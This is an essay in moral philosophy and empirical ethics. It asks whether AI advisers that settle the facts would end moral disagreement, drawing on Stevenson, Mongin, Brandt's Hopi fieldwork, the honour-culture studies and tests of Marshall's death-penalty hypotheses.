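# Would AI Advisers End Moral Disagreement by Settling the Facts?

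## What it means to settle the factual part of a moral disagreement

Moral disagreements usually involve facts as well as values. Two people may disagree about whether a city should open a supervised drug-use site, where people take illegal drugs near staff who can treat an overdose. They may care about different things, and they may also expect the site to save different numbers of lives. The factual part of a moral verdict consists of the beliefs it rests on about what is the case, what causes what, and what will happen. The value part consists of the weights, principles and ends that turn those beliefs into a verdict. Settling the factual part means bringing both people to the same true beliefs about everything that bears on the verdict. The remaining disagreement is whatever they still dispute after that.

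Philosophers have long argued about how much disagreement would remain once the facts were settled, and AI makes the question practical. An AI adviser is an AI system that informs the moral and political choices of a person or group, its principal, and leaves the ends to the principal. Suppose that each side of a dispute has a capable adviser and that the advisers agree on the facts. The principals would have little left to dispute if they had disagreed mostly because of factual mistakes. But if the dispute came mostly from values, it would continue, and the advisers would make each side better at winning it. The disagreements that matter most in practice are conflicts, in which the parties favour incompatible actions. If one person wants the site open to help drug users and another wants it open to keep needles out of the park, they disagree about something, but they aren't in conflict,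 because the city can satisfy them both.

### Belief and attitude

The usual way to separate the factual part of a moral disagreement from the rest comes from the American philosopher Charles Stevenson, who distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude in *Facts and Values* (1963). Two people disagree in belief when they hold incompatible beliefs and neither is content to let the other's stand, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other disfavours or favours less, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is, as when friends can't settle on a restaurant.

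Most moral arguments contain both disagreement about the facts and disagreement about what to pursue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates the difference with two medical researchers. They may both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a treatment works. Or they may agree about what two treatments would do for two diseases but disagree about which disease to cure when there is money for only one. More data would help resolve only the first disagreement.

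Stevenson used a wage dispute to argue that attitudes play a larger role than beliefs in moral disagreement. A union says that a company's workers ought to be paid more, and the company disagrees. The two sides may differ over the cost of living or the firm's earnings, but their attitudes determine which facts count. The company can correctly point out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, and the union will call this irrelevant because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. Attitudes also determine when the argument ends. Once the company agrees to raise pay, the union stops pressing its point about living costs, even though the company still doubts it. But nobody considers the dispute settled if the two sides agree on every fact and the company still refuses.

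Evidence can therefore end a moral dispute only when a change in belief happens to cause a change in attitude. It often does, as when a child learns that a live coal burns and stops wanting to touch it. In a 1937 paper, Stevenson gave a case where it might not. A is sympathetic by nature, B is cold, and they argue about a public dole. They could discover all the consequences of the dole and still disagree. Stevenson added a variant in which A is poor and unemployed and B is rich, but this differs from the original because the two men are divided largely by self-interest. The harder case is one where both parties sincerely want to do right.

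A fundamental moral disagreement is one that would survive if the parties shared all relevant factual beliefs and reasoned without error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) uses "radical" for roughly the same thing, a disagreement that would persist in ideal circumstances, and *An Alternative to Relativism* uses "deep". Lyreskog, Wilkinson and Atuire (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, list persistence under ideal conditions as one of seven marks of radical disagreement, along with emotional intensity, polarisation and social disruption. Those other marks describe how a dispute goes in public, and a dispute can have them when it rests on a factual mistake or lack them and still be fundamental.

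Stevenson held that moral judgements express attitudes, while moral realists hold that they are beliefs about moral truths. Both sides accept that many moral disputes stem from conflicting non-moral beliefs, so the division into a factual part and a value part holds whichever view is right.

Stevenson thought it possible that some disputes would outlast complete agreement on the facts, but on whether this was likely he wrote only "I shall not presume to say". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* quotes a stronger claim, made by the philosopher Richard Boyd in 1988, that agreement on non-moral issues would remove almost all disagreement about the moral issues of ordinary life. The economist Milton Friedman had made a similar conjecture about economic policy. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a book by the philosopher Mark Alfano, Alfano thinks that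 in most apparently fundamental disagreements between cultures, either one party is ignorant of the facts or the parties weight shared values differently. The second possibility is less reassuring than it may seem, as a small numerical example shows.

### The drug-use site in numbers

Suppose A and B judge the site in the same way. Each takes the number of lives the site saves per year, subtracts the badness of condoning drug use, measured in lives, and approves of the site if the result is positive. They share their values in Alfano's sense, because both want to save lives and both think it is bad to condone drug use. They differ only in how bad they think it is.

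A believes the site saves 10 lives a year and sets the badness at 1, which gives a score of +9. B believes it saves 2 and sets the badness at 5, which gives −3. Of the 12-point gap between the scores, 8 points come from the difference in belief (10 against 2) and 4 from the difference in value (5 against 1), so one could fairly call the dispute two-thirds factual.

Now their AI advisers establish the true number, and A and B both accept it. The gap between them drops to 4, whatever the true number is. But a city council has to either open the site or not, and whether A and B still favor opposite decisions depends on the true number.

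| Lives saved per year | A's score | B's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A believes 10, B believes 2 | +9 | −3 | conflict |
| Both accept 8 | +7 | +3 | both approve |
| Both accept 3 | +2 | −2 | conflict |
| Both accept 0 | −1 | −5 | both oppose |

If the truth is T, A's score is T − 1 and B's is T − 5. Both approve if T is above 5, and both oppose if it is below 1. They still disagree only if T is between 1 and 5; at 1 or 5, one of them is indifferent. The difference in values is the same in the last three rows of the table, but it causes disagreement in only one of them.

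A dispute can therefore be largely factual and still continue once the facts are settled. The range of T in which conflict survives is as wide as the difference in values, so, other things equal, people whose values are further apart will stay in conflict more often. But other things may not be equal, because a policy that saves hundreds of lives and raises only slight moral objections from anyone probably doesn't stay controversial for long. If so, the disputes that last will tend to be ones where T falls within the range in which conflict survives.

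### Agreement that rests on a mistake

If A and B swap beliefs but keep their values, A believes that the site saves 2 lives and scores it +1, while B believes that it saves 10 and scores it +5. Both approve, because B's higher estimate more than makes up for B's harsher judgement of condoning drug use. The site opens, and neither has any reason to ask how the other feels about condoning drug use. Then the advisers report that the true figure is 3. A's score rises to +2 and B's falls to −2, so the correction creates a new conflict in the city.

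A and B's disagreement was hidden because their differing factual beliefs led them to the same verdict despite their different values. The decision theorist Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity". In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he described a poor country whose people all want a bridge to their fast-modernising neighbour. Some believe the bridge will let in a flood of foreign goods, people and techniques, which they welcome because they want the old way of life gone. The rest treasure the old way of life and believe the bridge will leave it alone, bringing only a little convenience, because the country is too small to interest the neighbour's businessmen. Mongin argued that an international organisation ready to pay for the bridge should not treat the people's unanimity as a reason to build it.

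The algebra behind the bridge is short. Take an event E and two outcomes, c and c′. One option yields c if E happens and c′ if it doesn't, and the other option does the reverse. Working out the expected values, a person prefers the first option exactly when

(P(E) − P(not E)) × (U(c) − U(c′)) > 0,

where P is the person's probability and U the value the person puts on an outcome. Someone who thinks E likely and prefers c gets a positive number times a positive number. Someone who thinks E unlikely and prefers c′ gets a negative times a negative. They choose alike while opposing each other on both counts. If the probabilities of E are 0.8 and 0.2 and each person puts 10 points between the outcomes, both products come to 6. Convince both of them that the probability is 0.8, and the products become 6 and −6.

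Mongin also proved that such cases are plentiful in the standard theory of rational choice. If two people's probabilities differ at all and they rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree on infinitely many choices for opposed reasons. The proof covers every choice one could construct, so it doesn't show how many real policies have this kind of support, but it does mean we can't assume that none do. An estimate of how AI advisers would affect moral conflict has to subtract the conflicts they would uncover from the ones they would end.

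Uncovering a conflict need not be bad. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives an example of spurious unanimity in which two sides, both confident, agree to go to war. If each side expects to win, good advice to the one that is going to lose would end the agreement, and most people would consider that a gain.

### When a life counts for more to one than to the other

The clean division of 12 into 8 and 4 depended on A and B giving a life the same weight. Suppose instead that they score everything in points, with A giving each life saved 1.5 points and B giving it 0.5. The badness of condoning drug use stays at 1 point for A and 5 for B. If A still believes that 10 lives would be saved and B believes 2, the lives are worth 15 points to A and 1 point to B, so their scores for the lives alone differ by 14.

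One can still split the 14. Writing w for the weight and L for the believed number of lives,

w_A L_A − w_B L_B = (average w) × (L_A − L_B) + (average L) × (w_A − w_B).

If we use averages, the factual portion would be the difference in belief (8) times the average weight (1), which is 8, and the value portion would be the difference in weight (1) times the average belief (6), which is 6. But the factual portion then depends partly on the weights, and the value portion depends partly on the beliefs. Using averages is also only a convention. If we value the extra lives at A's weight, the factual portion is 12 and the remainder is 2. If we value them at B's weight, the factual portion is 4 and the remainder is 10. So in most realistic cases, anyone who reports that some percentage of a dispute is factual has made a choice of this kind.

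Settling the facts also has odder effects when A and B weigh lives differently. If the truth is 8, A scores the site at +11 and B at −1, so they are still in conflict, although 8 was enough to reconcile them when they weighed lives equally. If the truth is 20, A scores it at +29 and B at +5. Both now approve, so the conflict ends, even though the gap between their scores has grown from 18 before the facts were settled to 24. The gap grows because their different weights apply to a larger number of lives.

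### Beliefs that look factual

All of this assumes that we can tell which of B's inputs are beliefs and that those beliefs drive the verdict. Smyth (2019) doubts both assumptions in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*.

Some concepts that look descriptive are what Smyth calls covertly moral. People on both sides of the abortion debate agree that killing a person is gravely wrong, but how they apply the word "person" already depends on their moral views, so they can't settle the debate just by finding out what a person is. Smyth finds the same thing in the history of racism, which philosophers often attribute to false beliefs about who is human. The twelfth-century abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could be human, but he wrote it in a tirade addressed to Jews, so he can hardly have thought that they were unable to follow an argument. He was condemning them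 for denying that Christ was the son of God, and no finding about their mental powers would have answered him. The drug-use site raises a milder form of the same problem, because an adviser can count overdoses but can't determine by counting whether the site "condones" drug use.

Smyth's other doubt concerns reasons that people give after they have reached a verdict. Someone might say that cockroaches ought to be exterminated because they spread disease. If you prove that they don't, this person will probably still want them exterminated, because the view came from disgust. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people form or defend factual beliefs because those beliefs suit a verdict they already hold. Correcting such a belief doesn't change the verdict. In the example, B would accept that the site saves 8 lives but then decide that condoning drug use is as bad as losing 11, which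 brings the score back to −3.

Smyth roughly estimates how often this undermines the factual explanation. If gut feeling produces 75% of moral beliefs and factual belief the other 25%, then both beliefs come from gut feeling in 56% of opposed pairs, and both come from factual belief in only 6%. Smyth bases the assumed 75% loosely on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that intuition drives the great majority of moral judgements. The calculation also assumes that the two sides of a dispute form their beliefs independently, which may not be true. In the remaining 38% or so of pairs, a factual belief drives only one side, and correcting it could end a good many of those disputes. The 6% is therefore an uncertain lower bound on the share of disputes that correcting the facts could end. The cockroach point, that a person's stated reason is weak evidence of what would change their mind, doesn't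 depend on this calculation.

### What the remainder calls for

Suppose the advisers have established that the figure is 3, and A and B are at +2 and −2. We can then ask what kind of disagreement they have. The philosopher Pamela Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three kinds by what one ought to do about them.

If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, they need evidence, and an AI system that knows it is closed need not give Alice's opinion any weight. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there is no truth to find, so they need a fair compromise. Emma and Fred disagree about whether they must give their holiday money to charity. Their disagreement isn't a clash of preferences, since they may want the holiday equally and be equally keen to take it only if it is permissible. Facts about the holiday,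 such as the weather forecast, won't settle it either.

Robinson finds that none of the available remedies is obviously right for moral disputes like Emma and Fred's. People can treat each view as evidence about the moral truth and hedge between them. If there is an even chance that Emma and Fred have a duty to give, and neglecting such a duty would be very bad, they should perhaps give to be safe. People can also treat the dispute as one about preferences, and vote or bargain. Or they can apply a moral theory, though people disagree about those as well. If A and B split the difference, they put the badness at 3 and the site scores exactly zero. Hedging evenly between their views gives the same result. A and B might do better to bargain over something the score leaves out, such as where the site goes or how long its trial runs.

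Robinson asks how an AI system that makes the decision itself should proceed. An AI adviser that leaves the goals to its principal lets A and B choose the remedy.

### Four ways of finding out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that how much moral disagreement is fundamental is essentially an empirical question, though researchers have seldom designed studies to answer it. It adds that confident estimates may be premature while philosophers still dispute what counts as an error. For instance, some treat the influence of emotion on a moral judgement as a distortion, while others think emotion can help people see what matters. The existing evidence comes from four kinds of study.

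The direct approach is to show A and B good evidence that the site saves 8 lives, then ask them again whether they support it. But informing people does not always convince them. If B still opposes the site, the reason may be B's values, but B may also distrust the figure or hold some other belief, perhaps about crime in the neighbourhood, that nobody addressed.

Stipulating the facts avoids the problem of distrust. The researcher asks people to suppose that the site saves 8 lives, and can then change the number until their answer flips. For A and B, this would reveal the values of 1 and 5 directly. The method works only if people can really suppose what they don't believe. They tend to fill in an imaginary case with what they think about the real one, and they may predict poorly how they would react if the imaginary case were true.

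Researchers can instead look for people who already share the relevant beliefs, such as specialists in one field, or two communities that know the same things about some practice. They then don't have to persuade anyone of the facts or ask anyone to imagine them. But specialists chose their field and trained together, so they may agree because they had similar values from the start. When two communities disagree, researchers have to show that no difference in factual belief remains, which is hard because they could always have missed one.

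Statistical estimates can cover a whole population, which no experiment could educate. A survey records people's opinions, their background and how much they know, and a model then predicts what each person would think if they had the same background but knew as much as the best informed. The prediction holds only if knowledge causes the difference in opinion between people who know more and people who know less. People who follow politics closely differ in interest and temperament from others of the same age, income and schooling, and the estimated effect of knowledge will include the effects of any such differences the survey failed to measure.

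## Brandt's fieldwork among the Hopi and the search for a purely moral disagreement

Some of the most striking moral disagreements are between cultures, and even these may be about facts. Suppose children in one society kill their parents when the parents grow feeble, and people in another society are horrified. In the often-told version of this example, the first society believes that people enter the next life in the physical condition they were in when they died, so a child who waits too long condemns a parent to permanent frailty. The American philosopher Richard Brandt gave a similar case in *Ethical Relativism* (1967) and pointed out that both societies might accept the same principle, that children should do whatever a parent's long-run welfare requires. They would then disagree only about what happens after death.

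This explanation makes the dispute entirely factual, but that doesn't mean anyone could settle it. An AI adviser could tell each society what the other believes about the afterlife without being able to check whether either is right.

### The same act with a different meaning

As Ragsdale recounts in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, the psychologist Karl Duncker argued in 1939 that before we conclude that two groups value an act differently, we have to ask whether it is the same act to both of them. That depends on its "situational meaning", the relevant features of the situation as the person acting understands it. Duncker's example was lending money at interest. In Biblical times this was the sin of usury, because people generally borrowed out of desperate need and the lender profited from that need. Under capitalism people borrow to invest, and it seems fair for the lender to get a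 share of the profits.

In the moneylending case, a Biblical moralist and a modern banker might agree completely, both condemning interest on a loan to a starving neighbour and allowing it on a loan to a factory. Only the usual circumstances of lending have changed. But in the case of the aged parents, the two societies do disagree, because they have incompatible beliefs about what killing a parent does to the parent.

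Duncker proposed that whenever two groups judge an act differently, they also understand it differently, because the value people give an act follows from what they take it to mean. The social psychologist Solomon Asch developed the idea in 1952, arguing that relativists have to show that people can judge an identical situation in opposite ways. He argued that relativists had mostly assumed this without looking closely at how each group saw the situation.

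Ragsdale offers some evidence for Duncker's view from a survey in which people rank words such as "equality" by importance. When Ragsdale asked respondents what the words meant to them, their interpretations tended to vary with their rankings. For example, someone who ranked equality first meant something very different by it from someone who ranked it last. But this supports Duncker only if people settle on a word's meaning before they rank it. Someone may instead describe equality as enforced sameness because they already dislike egalitarian policies. Ragsdale also applies Duncker's analysis to abortion, tracing the dispute to beliefs about whether the fetus is fully human. This argument is open to Smyth's objection that such beliefs already contain a moral view.

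### Birds on a string

Duncker's hypothesis would fail if someone found two groups who believed the same things about an act and still judged it differently. Anthropologists had described many practices that shocked outsiders, but had seldom recorded enough about people's religious and other factual beliefs to show whether those beliefs explained the practices. Brandt therefore did his own fieldwork among the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest, and published the results in *Hopi Ethics* (1954).

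The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his best-known example. Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them as "pets", tied to a string. They played with the birds so roughly that few lived long. One informant told Brandt, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this." Brandt thought that white Americans typically viewed animal suffering very differently.

He then looked for a belief that would explain the difference, a search he discussed in *Ethical Theory* (1959). His informants didn't believe that animals are incapable of feeling pain. They also didn't believe that animals are rewarded in the afterlife for what they suffer, a belief that would have made the case much like that of the aged parents. Brandt found no other plausible candidate and concluded that the best explanation was a "basic difference of attitude".

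Brandt was guarded about how much fieldwork of this kind can establish. In *Ethical Relativism* he described two general obstacles. The first is showing that two groups see an act as having the same properties, since theft may not be the same thing where people have a different system of property. A researcher can try to rule out such differences by asking very abstract questions, but informants may not understand them, which makes their answers unreliable. The second is showing that the two groups' appraisals really conflict. Brandt wasn't sure, for example, that a Navajo's lack of guilt about doing something means he thinks it permissible.

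The bird example mostly avoids the worry about whether the act is the same, because playing with a bird on a string is the same act under any system of property or kinship. It is more vulnerable to the worry about appraisal. "Nobody objects" could mean that Hopi adults saw nothing wrong with the play, or that they thought it slightly wrong but not worth scolding a child about. On the second reading, the two cultures would agree that the bird's suffering counts against the play but differ over how much, which is still a difference in values, though a smaller one.

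### The belief that nobody has found yet

Brandt may have missed something. Moral realists often hold that people would converge on the moral truth if they were rational and well informed, so they have a reason to keep looking for what he missed. The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias use the term "defusing explanation" for one that traces a moral disagreement to ignorance, bias or some other shortcoming. Boyd's claim that agreement on non-moral issues would remove almost all ordinary moral disagreement implies that a defusing explanation based on facts is nearly always available.

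The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams used Duncker's idea against Brandt in 1997. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that every practice and utterance has a meaning peculiar to its culture, so when people from two cultures seem to disagree, we can't be certain they are talking about the same thing. She called the difficulty of establishing a deep disagreement between cultures "insuperable". Perhaps the play with the birds had a meaning for the Hopi that Brandt, as an outsider, never knew to ask about.

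The encyclopedia entry, which Doris co-wrote, replies that if observation and interviews are this unreliable, they can't support claims of underlying agreement either. That seems right, because someone who says that the Hopi and white Americans share basic values and differ only over some unidentified fact is also making a claim about what people in two cultures believe.

How much a failed search should count depends on how good the search was. Suppose that before Brandt's fieldwork you thought it 80% likely that a factual difference explained the disagreement about the birds. Suppose also that if there was one, his questions had a 70% chance of finding it, and that if there wasn't, he would find nothing. Write p for the first probability and d for the second. After he comes back with nothing, the probability that a factual difference explains the case is

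p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p),

which is 0.24/0.44, or about 55%. With a 90% chance of finding the difference, it falls to about 29%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show what someone who calls the difficulty insuperable is committed to. If d is zero for every possible search, the probability stays at 80% however many anthropologists come back with nothing, and no fieldwork could ever count against the factual explanation.

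The reply works as evidence when it specifies a belief that researchers can look for. They would want to find that the Hopi held the belief and white Americans didn't, and ideally that Hopi who had given it up started objecting to the play. There could be another belief behind any disagreement, so that possibility alone is not evidence about this one.

Duncker's hypothesis can also become impossible to refute in a less obvious way. If someone says that the bird's pain "means" less to the Hopi, and this only says that they care about it less, then a difference in values counts as a difference in meaning by definition, whatever anyone discovers. The hypothesis has content only if we can describe the meaning of an act without mentioning how much anyone minds it.

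### Honour in the American South

Doris and Plakias answered the defusing reply in "How to Argue about Disagreement" (2008) by testing the standard defusing explanations on disagreements that psychologists had studied closely. Their main example came from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who argued in 1996 that white southerners in the United States had kept a "culture of honour", in which a man has to answer an insult, with violence if necessary. Nisbett and Cohen traced this culture to settlers from herding regions of Britain. Herds are easy to steal, so where the law was weak, a herder protected his animals by being known as someone to fear.

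Nisbett and Cohen found in surveys that white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts. In one of two experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they wrote to hundreds of employers around the country, posing as a hardworking 27-year-old job seeker from Michigan with one conviction. They told some employers that he had killed a man in a fight, after the man announced in a bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and dared him to step outside. They told others that he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies they assessed, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic and cooperative than northern ones about the killing, and the regions didn't differ about the theft. One southern employer wrote that anyone could have ended up in the applicant's situation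 and invited him to stop by, while no northern reply was nearly as sympathetic.

For the other experiment, they recruited white male students from the South and the North at the University of Michigan and took saliva samples on the pretext of measuring blood sugar. An actor then bumped into some of the students in a narrow corridor and called each of them an "asshole". Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose roughly 80% in the insulted southerners, 35% in the insulted northerners, and about 40% in students from either region who weren't insulted. Testosterone rose a little over 10% in the insulted southerners and about 5% in everyone else.

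Doris and Plakias then considered possible defusing explanations. Self-interest does not explain the difference well, because southerners gain little economically by being quick to fight, and the employers were being kind to a stranger. There is also no independent evidence that southerners reason worse than northerners. As for the facts, people in both regions would presumably agree that the man in the bar had humiliated the applicant and that "asshole" is an insult.

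Of these results, the letters come closest to recording a moral judgement about violence. A rise in cortisol shows only that an insult upset someone, who may still think it wrong to throw a punch. Even so, the philosopher Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, questioned whether northerners and southerners disagree about what is permissible, as Fitzpatrick reports in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (2014). Southerners may just be readier to forgive, or northerners may disapprove of the same acts more strongly.

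A difference of degree can still put people on opposite sides, as it did over the drug-use site. An employer has to hire the applicant or turn him down, and a legislature has to decide how much force a person may use in self-defence. Nisbett and Cohen noted that southern states allow more force.

Doris and Plakias also gave little attention to one factual belief that Nisbett and Cohen's own theory suggests. If a violent reputation once protected a herder, a southerner may still believe that a man who lets an insult pass will suffer worse ones later, while a northerner may think he can walk away without consequences. We can't tell from the employers' letters what the writers expected. Brandt at least asked the Hopi whether birds feel pain, and a researcher could ask southerners just as directly what happens to men who back down.

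*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* argues against Nisbett and Cohen's account of honour as a means of deterrence, and treats it instead as a set of rules for competing over prestige. On that view, correcting someone's beliefs about deterrence would do little to change their sense of honour, and the two cultures differ more than Doris and Plakias supposed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that Southerners might still give up honour if they came to see vividly how much killing it leads to. But they might also decide that honour is worth those deaths. People who repeated the old motto "Death before dishonor" presumably knew that death was bad and thought dishonour was worse.

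### One innocent man and a mob

Doris and Plakias's second example stipulates most of the facts. Fitzpatrick describes the study, in which the psychologist Kaiping Peng and colleagues had Chinese undergraduates and American undergraduates of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone at once, the townspeople will riot and many people will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man, which prevents the riot. The American students tended to say that the authorities had done the wrong thing, while the Chinese students tended to say that the authorities had done the right thing and that the townspeople were the ones responsible for the man's punishment.

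The researchers also asked factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering, and found no significant difference between the groups. This improves on the honour experiments because it tests directly for some differences in belief. But students who agreed about the suffering could still have disagreed about other facts. Americans might have expected the frame-up to be exposed eventually, or thought that giving in to one mob would encourage the next. The data were still unpublished when Fitzpatrick wrote, and he reports which way each group leaned but not by how much.

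Even so, the case is promising. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, gives the sacrifice of one innocent person for a hundred as an example of a dispute that relativists think disagreement about the facts can't explain. Anyone who learns that the riot would kill 100 people still has to decide whether that justifies punishing a man who did nothing.

Fitzpatrick thinks the two groups may have more in common than their verdicts suggest. By blaming the townspeople, the Chinese students seemed to accept that the innocent man was wronged. Both groups might value individual liberty and social harmony but weigh them differently. *Defending Moral Realism from Empirical Evidence of Disagreement* (2013), by C. D. Meyers, builds a general defence of realism on a similar idea. Perhaps there are several true moral principles, which all carry some weight but never automatically override one another,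 and people in different cultures can accept all of them and still disagree about cases. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) criticises this defence.

Whichever of them is right about realism, people who share these principles but weigh them differently can still disagree about whether to frame the innocent man. Explaining a disagreement can therefore remove its significance for metaethics without resolving the practical conflict.

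Fitzpatrick's main objection is that these disagreements may not show what the southern employers and the undergraduates would think after careful reflection. People make most moral judgements quickly and intuitively, and they pick up many of their norms from those around them without examining them. Many realists think that moral inquiry requires working back and forth between principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, and neither group had done this. The objection is fair, because a fundamental disagreement has to survive good reasoning too, but it does not support the claim that facts alone would have led these people to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that philosophers describe the back-and-forth method too vaguely for anyone to tell whether a given person has applied it competently.

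Fraser and Hauser, who rejected the honour case, found a study by Linda Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) more convincing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes it as a compelling example. Most Westerners think it worse to cause a harm than to let the same harm happen. Abarbanell and Hauser found that rural Mayans in the Mexican state of Chiapas judged the two equally bad, while Mayans in a nearby city judged more as Westerners do. The harm was identical in each comparison, which rules out the obvious factual explanation, that the villagers expected different amounts of harm. Their answers could still come from some belief about the people in the stories, such as how easily a bystander could have helped.

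### Existence and frequency

Together, these cases make it likely that purely moral disagreement exists. An undiscovered factual belief might explain any one of them, but it would be a strange coincidence if such beliefs about birds, insults and mobs explained all three.

These cases are of very little help in estimating what share of moral disputes are fundamental, because Brandt went looking for a disagreement that facts couldn't explain, and Doris and Plakias picked the studies that best suited their argument. Boyd's claim covered only *almost* all ordinary moral disagreement, so he could concede that the disagreements over the birds, the honour killing and the mob are fundamental without giving up his claim.

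There is also evidence of moral agreement. Fitzpatrick complains that Doris and his colleagues discuss only research on disagreement, and cites work by John Mikhail that found striking similarities across cultures in judgements about battery. By 1967 Brandt thought that the early anthropologists had exaggerated moral diversity. He wrote in *Ethical Relativism* that societies tend to agree on whatever they need to survive and live together tolerably, and that fundamental differences are more likely elsewhere. One of his examples of agreement was a universal disapproval of cruelty. This seems inconsistent with what the Hopi children did to the birds, unless the Hopi didn't consider it cruel.

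Researchers could list every difference between cultures and still learn little about arguments within one country, where people grow up with many of the same norms but can hold very different beliefs about what a policy does. To find out how many of those arguments would continue if people agreed on the facts, researchers have to start with disputes people are actually having, whether or not they look like good examples.

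## The death penalty and Justice Marshall's prediction about informed citizens

The dispute over the death penalty is of this kind. In 1972, US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall predicted that most people would oppose the death penalty if they knew the facts about it. Researchers have since published around 30 tests of his prediction, most of them in the United States.

### Marshall's three claims

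Marshall made the prediction in his 1972 opinion in *Furman v. Georgia*, where he had to decide whether the death penalty is one of the "cruel and unusual" punishments that the Eighth Amendment forbids. The Court judges this partly by the public's standards of decency, so popular support for a punishment counts in its favour. Marshall argued that Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment, and that what mattered was the opinion they would hold if they were informed. He thought they would then find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable".

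The Court struck down Georgia's system of capital punishment, but states soon passed new death penalty laws. In his 1976 dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia*, Marshall admitted that these laws were evidence of what Americans accept, but he did not think they were conclusive, because they didn't show what an informed public would accept.

Public opinion has since moved part of the way towards the opposition Marshall expected. In October 2025, Gallup found 52% of Americans in favour of the death penalty. The Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in 2025* (2025) describes this as a five-decade low. In July 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found 84% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats in favour. But polls like these can't test Marshall's prediction, because they don't show whether the people who changed their minds had learned more about the death penalty.

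Researchers divide Marshall's argument into three claims, known as the Marshall hypotheses. The first is that most people know little about the death penalty, and the second is that learning about it turns them against it. The third is that information will not change the minds of people who support the death penalty as retribution, because they think murderers deserve to die whether or not executions do any further good.

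The third claim bears most directly on whether facts can end a moral dispute. Thomas (1977), in *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty*, traced public support for executions to two beliefs: that some crimes deserve death, and that executions deter other criminals. If everyone learned that executions deter nobody, supporters who wanted them only to save lives would no longer have a reason to do so, but supporters who think murderers deserve to die still would. If the third claim is right, information should split supporters along these lines, and those who still support executions would be in fundamental disagreement with opponents.

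The claim is therefore about a difference between two changes:

D = (fall in support among non-retributivists) − (fall in support among retributivists).

Marshall's third claim implies that D is above zero. D is zero if information moves both groups equally or moves neither.

### A semester on the death penalty

*Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment* (Vidmar and Sarat, 1976) reported the first well-known test of Marshall's prediction. In a random sample of 181 adults in Amherst, Massachusetts, some read an essay of about 1,500 words arguing that the death penalty doesn't deter crime, and others read about its physical and psychological effects on prisoners. Support fell, especially after the deterrence essay, but probably not by enough to put a majority against the death penalty. In a Canadian test published in 1981, opposition rose from 33% to about 71%, but that study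 had only 39 participants, all student volunteers.

One essay hardly makes anyone well informed, so the criminologist Robert Bohm began to use whole college courses on the death penalty, testing students' knowledge and opinions before and after. In *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991) found at least qualified support for all three claims. Students began the course knowing little. The informed group opposed the death penalty on some measures but not on others. Knowledge had little effect on students to the extent that their support rested on retribution, so D was above zero, as Marshall had predicted.

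The changes didn't last. Bohm, Vogel and Maisto (1993), in *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion*, sent questionnaires to 120 former students two or three years after a month-long class, and 88% replied. Their general opinions of the death penalty had shifted during the class but had since almost returned to where they started. Their answers about being personally involved had never shifted much. Their responses to seven of 11 reasons for supporting or opposing the death penalty had also changed during the class and then changed back. Bohm and Vogel (2004), in *More Than Ten Years After*, found that support had risen slightly since the first follow-up. A smaller study in 1995 found no such rebound about a year after a course in which its 23 students had led much of the discussion.

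The rebound could mean that the students forgot what they had learned, or that they remembered it but it no longer bothered them. An AI adviser can remind the person it advises of a forgotten fact whenever the subject comes up, but a reminder would not help if the fact had mattered only while a professor was talking about it.

Bohm's early courses also had no comparison group, so students might have changed their views for reasons unrelated to the material, such as wanting to agree with the professor. *Can Information Change Public Opinion?* (Cochran and Chamlin, 2005) had the same problem. Its subjects were 70 criminology students in Florida who took a six-week summer course. Their knowledge and opinions tended to change together in the direction Marshall expected, but retributivists were no more resistant than the other students, so D is about zero.

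Lee, Bohm and Pazzani (2014), in *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion*, added a control group from another criminal justice class. Strongly retributive supporters did not change their opinions after the death penalty course, which Lee and colleagues counted as strong support for the third claim. But weakly retributive supporters didn't change theirs either. D was again about zero, this time because neither group changed. The retributivists' lack of change is weak evidence about retribution if people with other reasons were just as hard to persuade. The course didn't change students' retributive views either.

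Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022), in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, tried to reduce the professor's influence. The 122 students, at a small Catholic university in the American Northeast, all had the same instructor, who presented both sides and tried to hide her own position. Their average score on 18 factual questions rose from 49% to 64%. Their opposition to the death penalty rose by about 5% of the scale's range, from 30.3 to 32.45 on a scale from 11 to 55. Their willingness to watch or take part in an execution did not change significantly.

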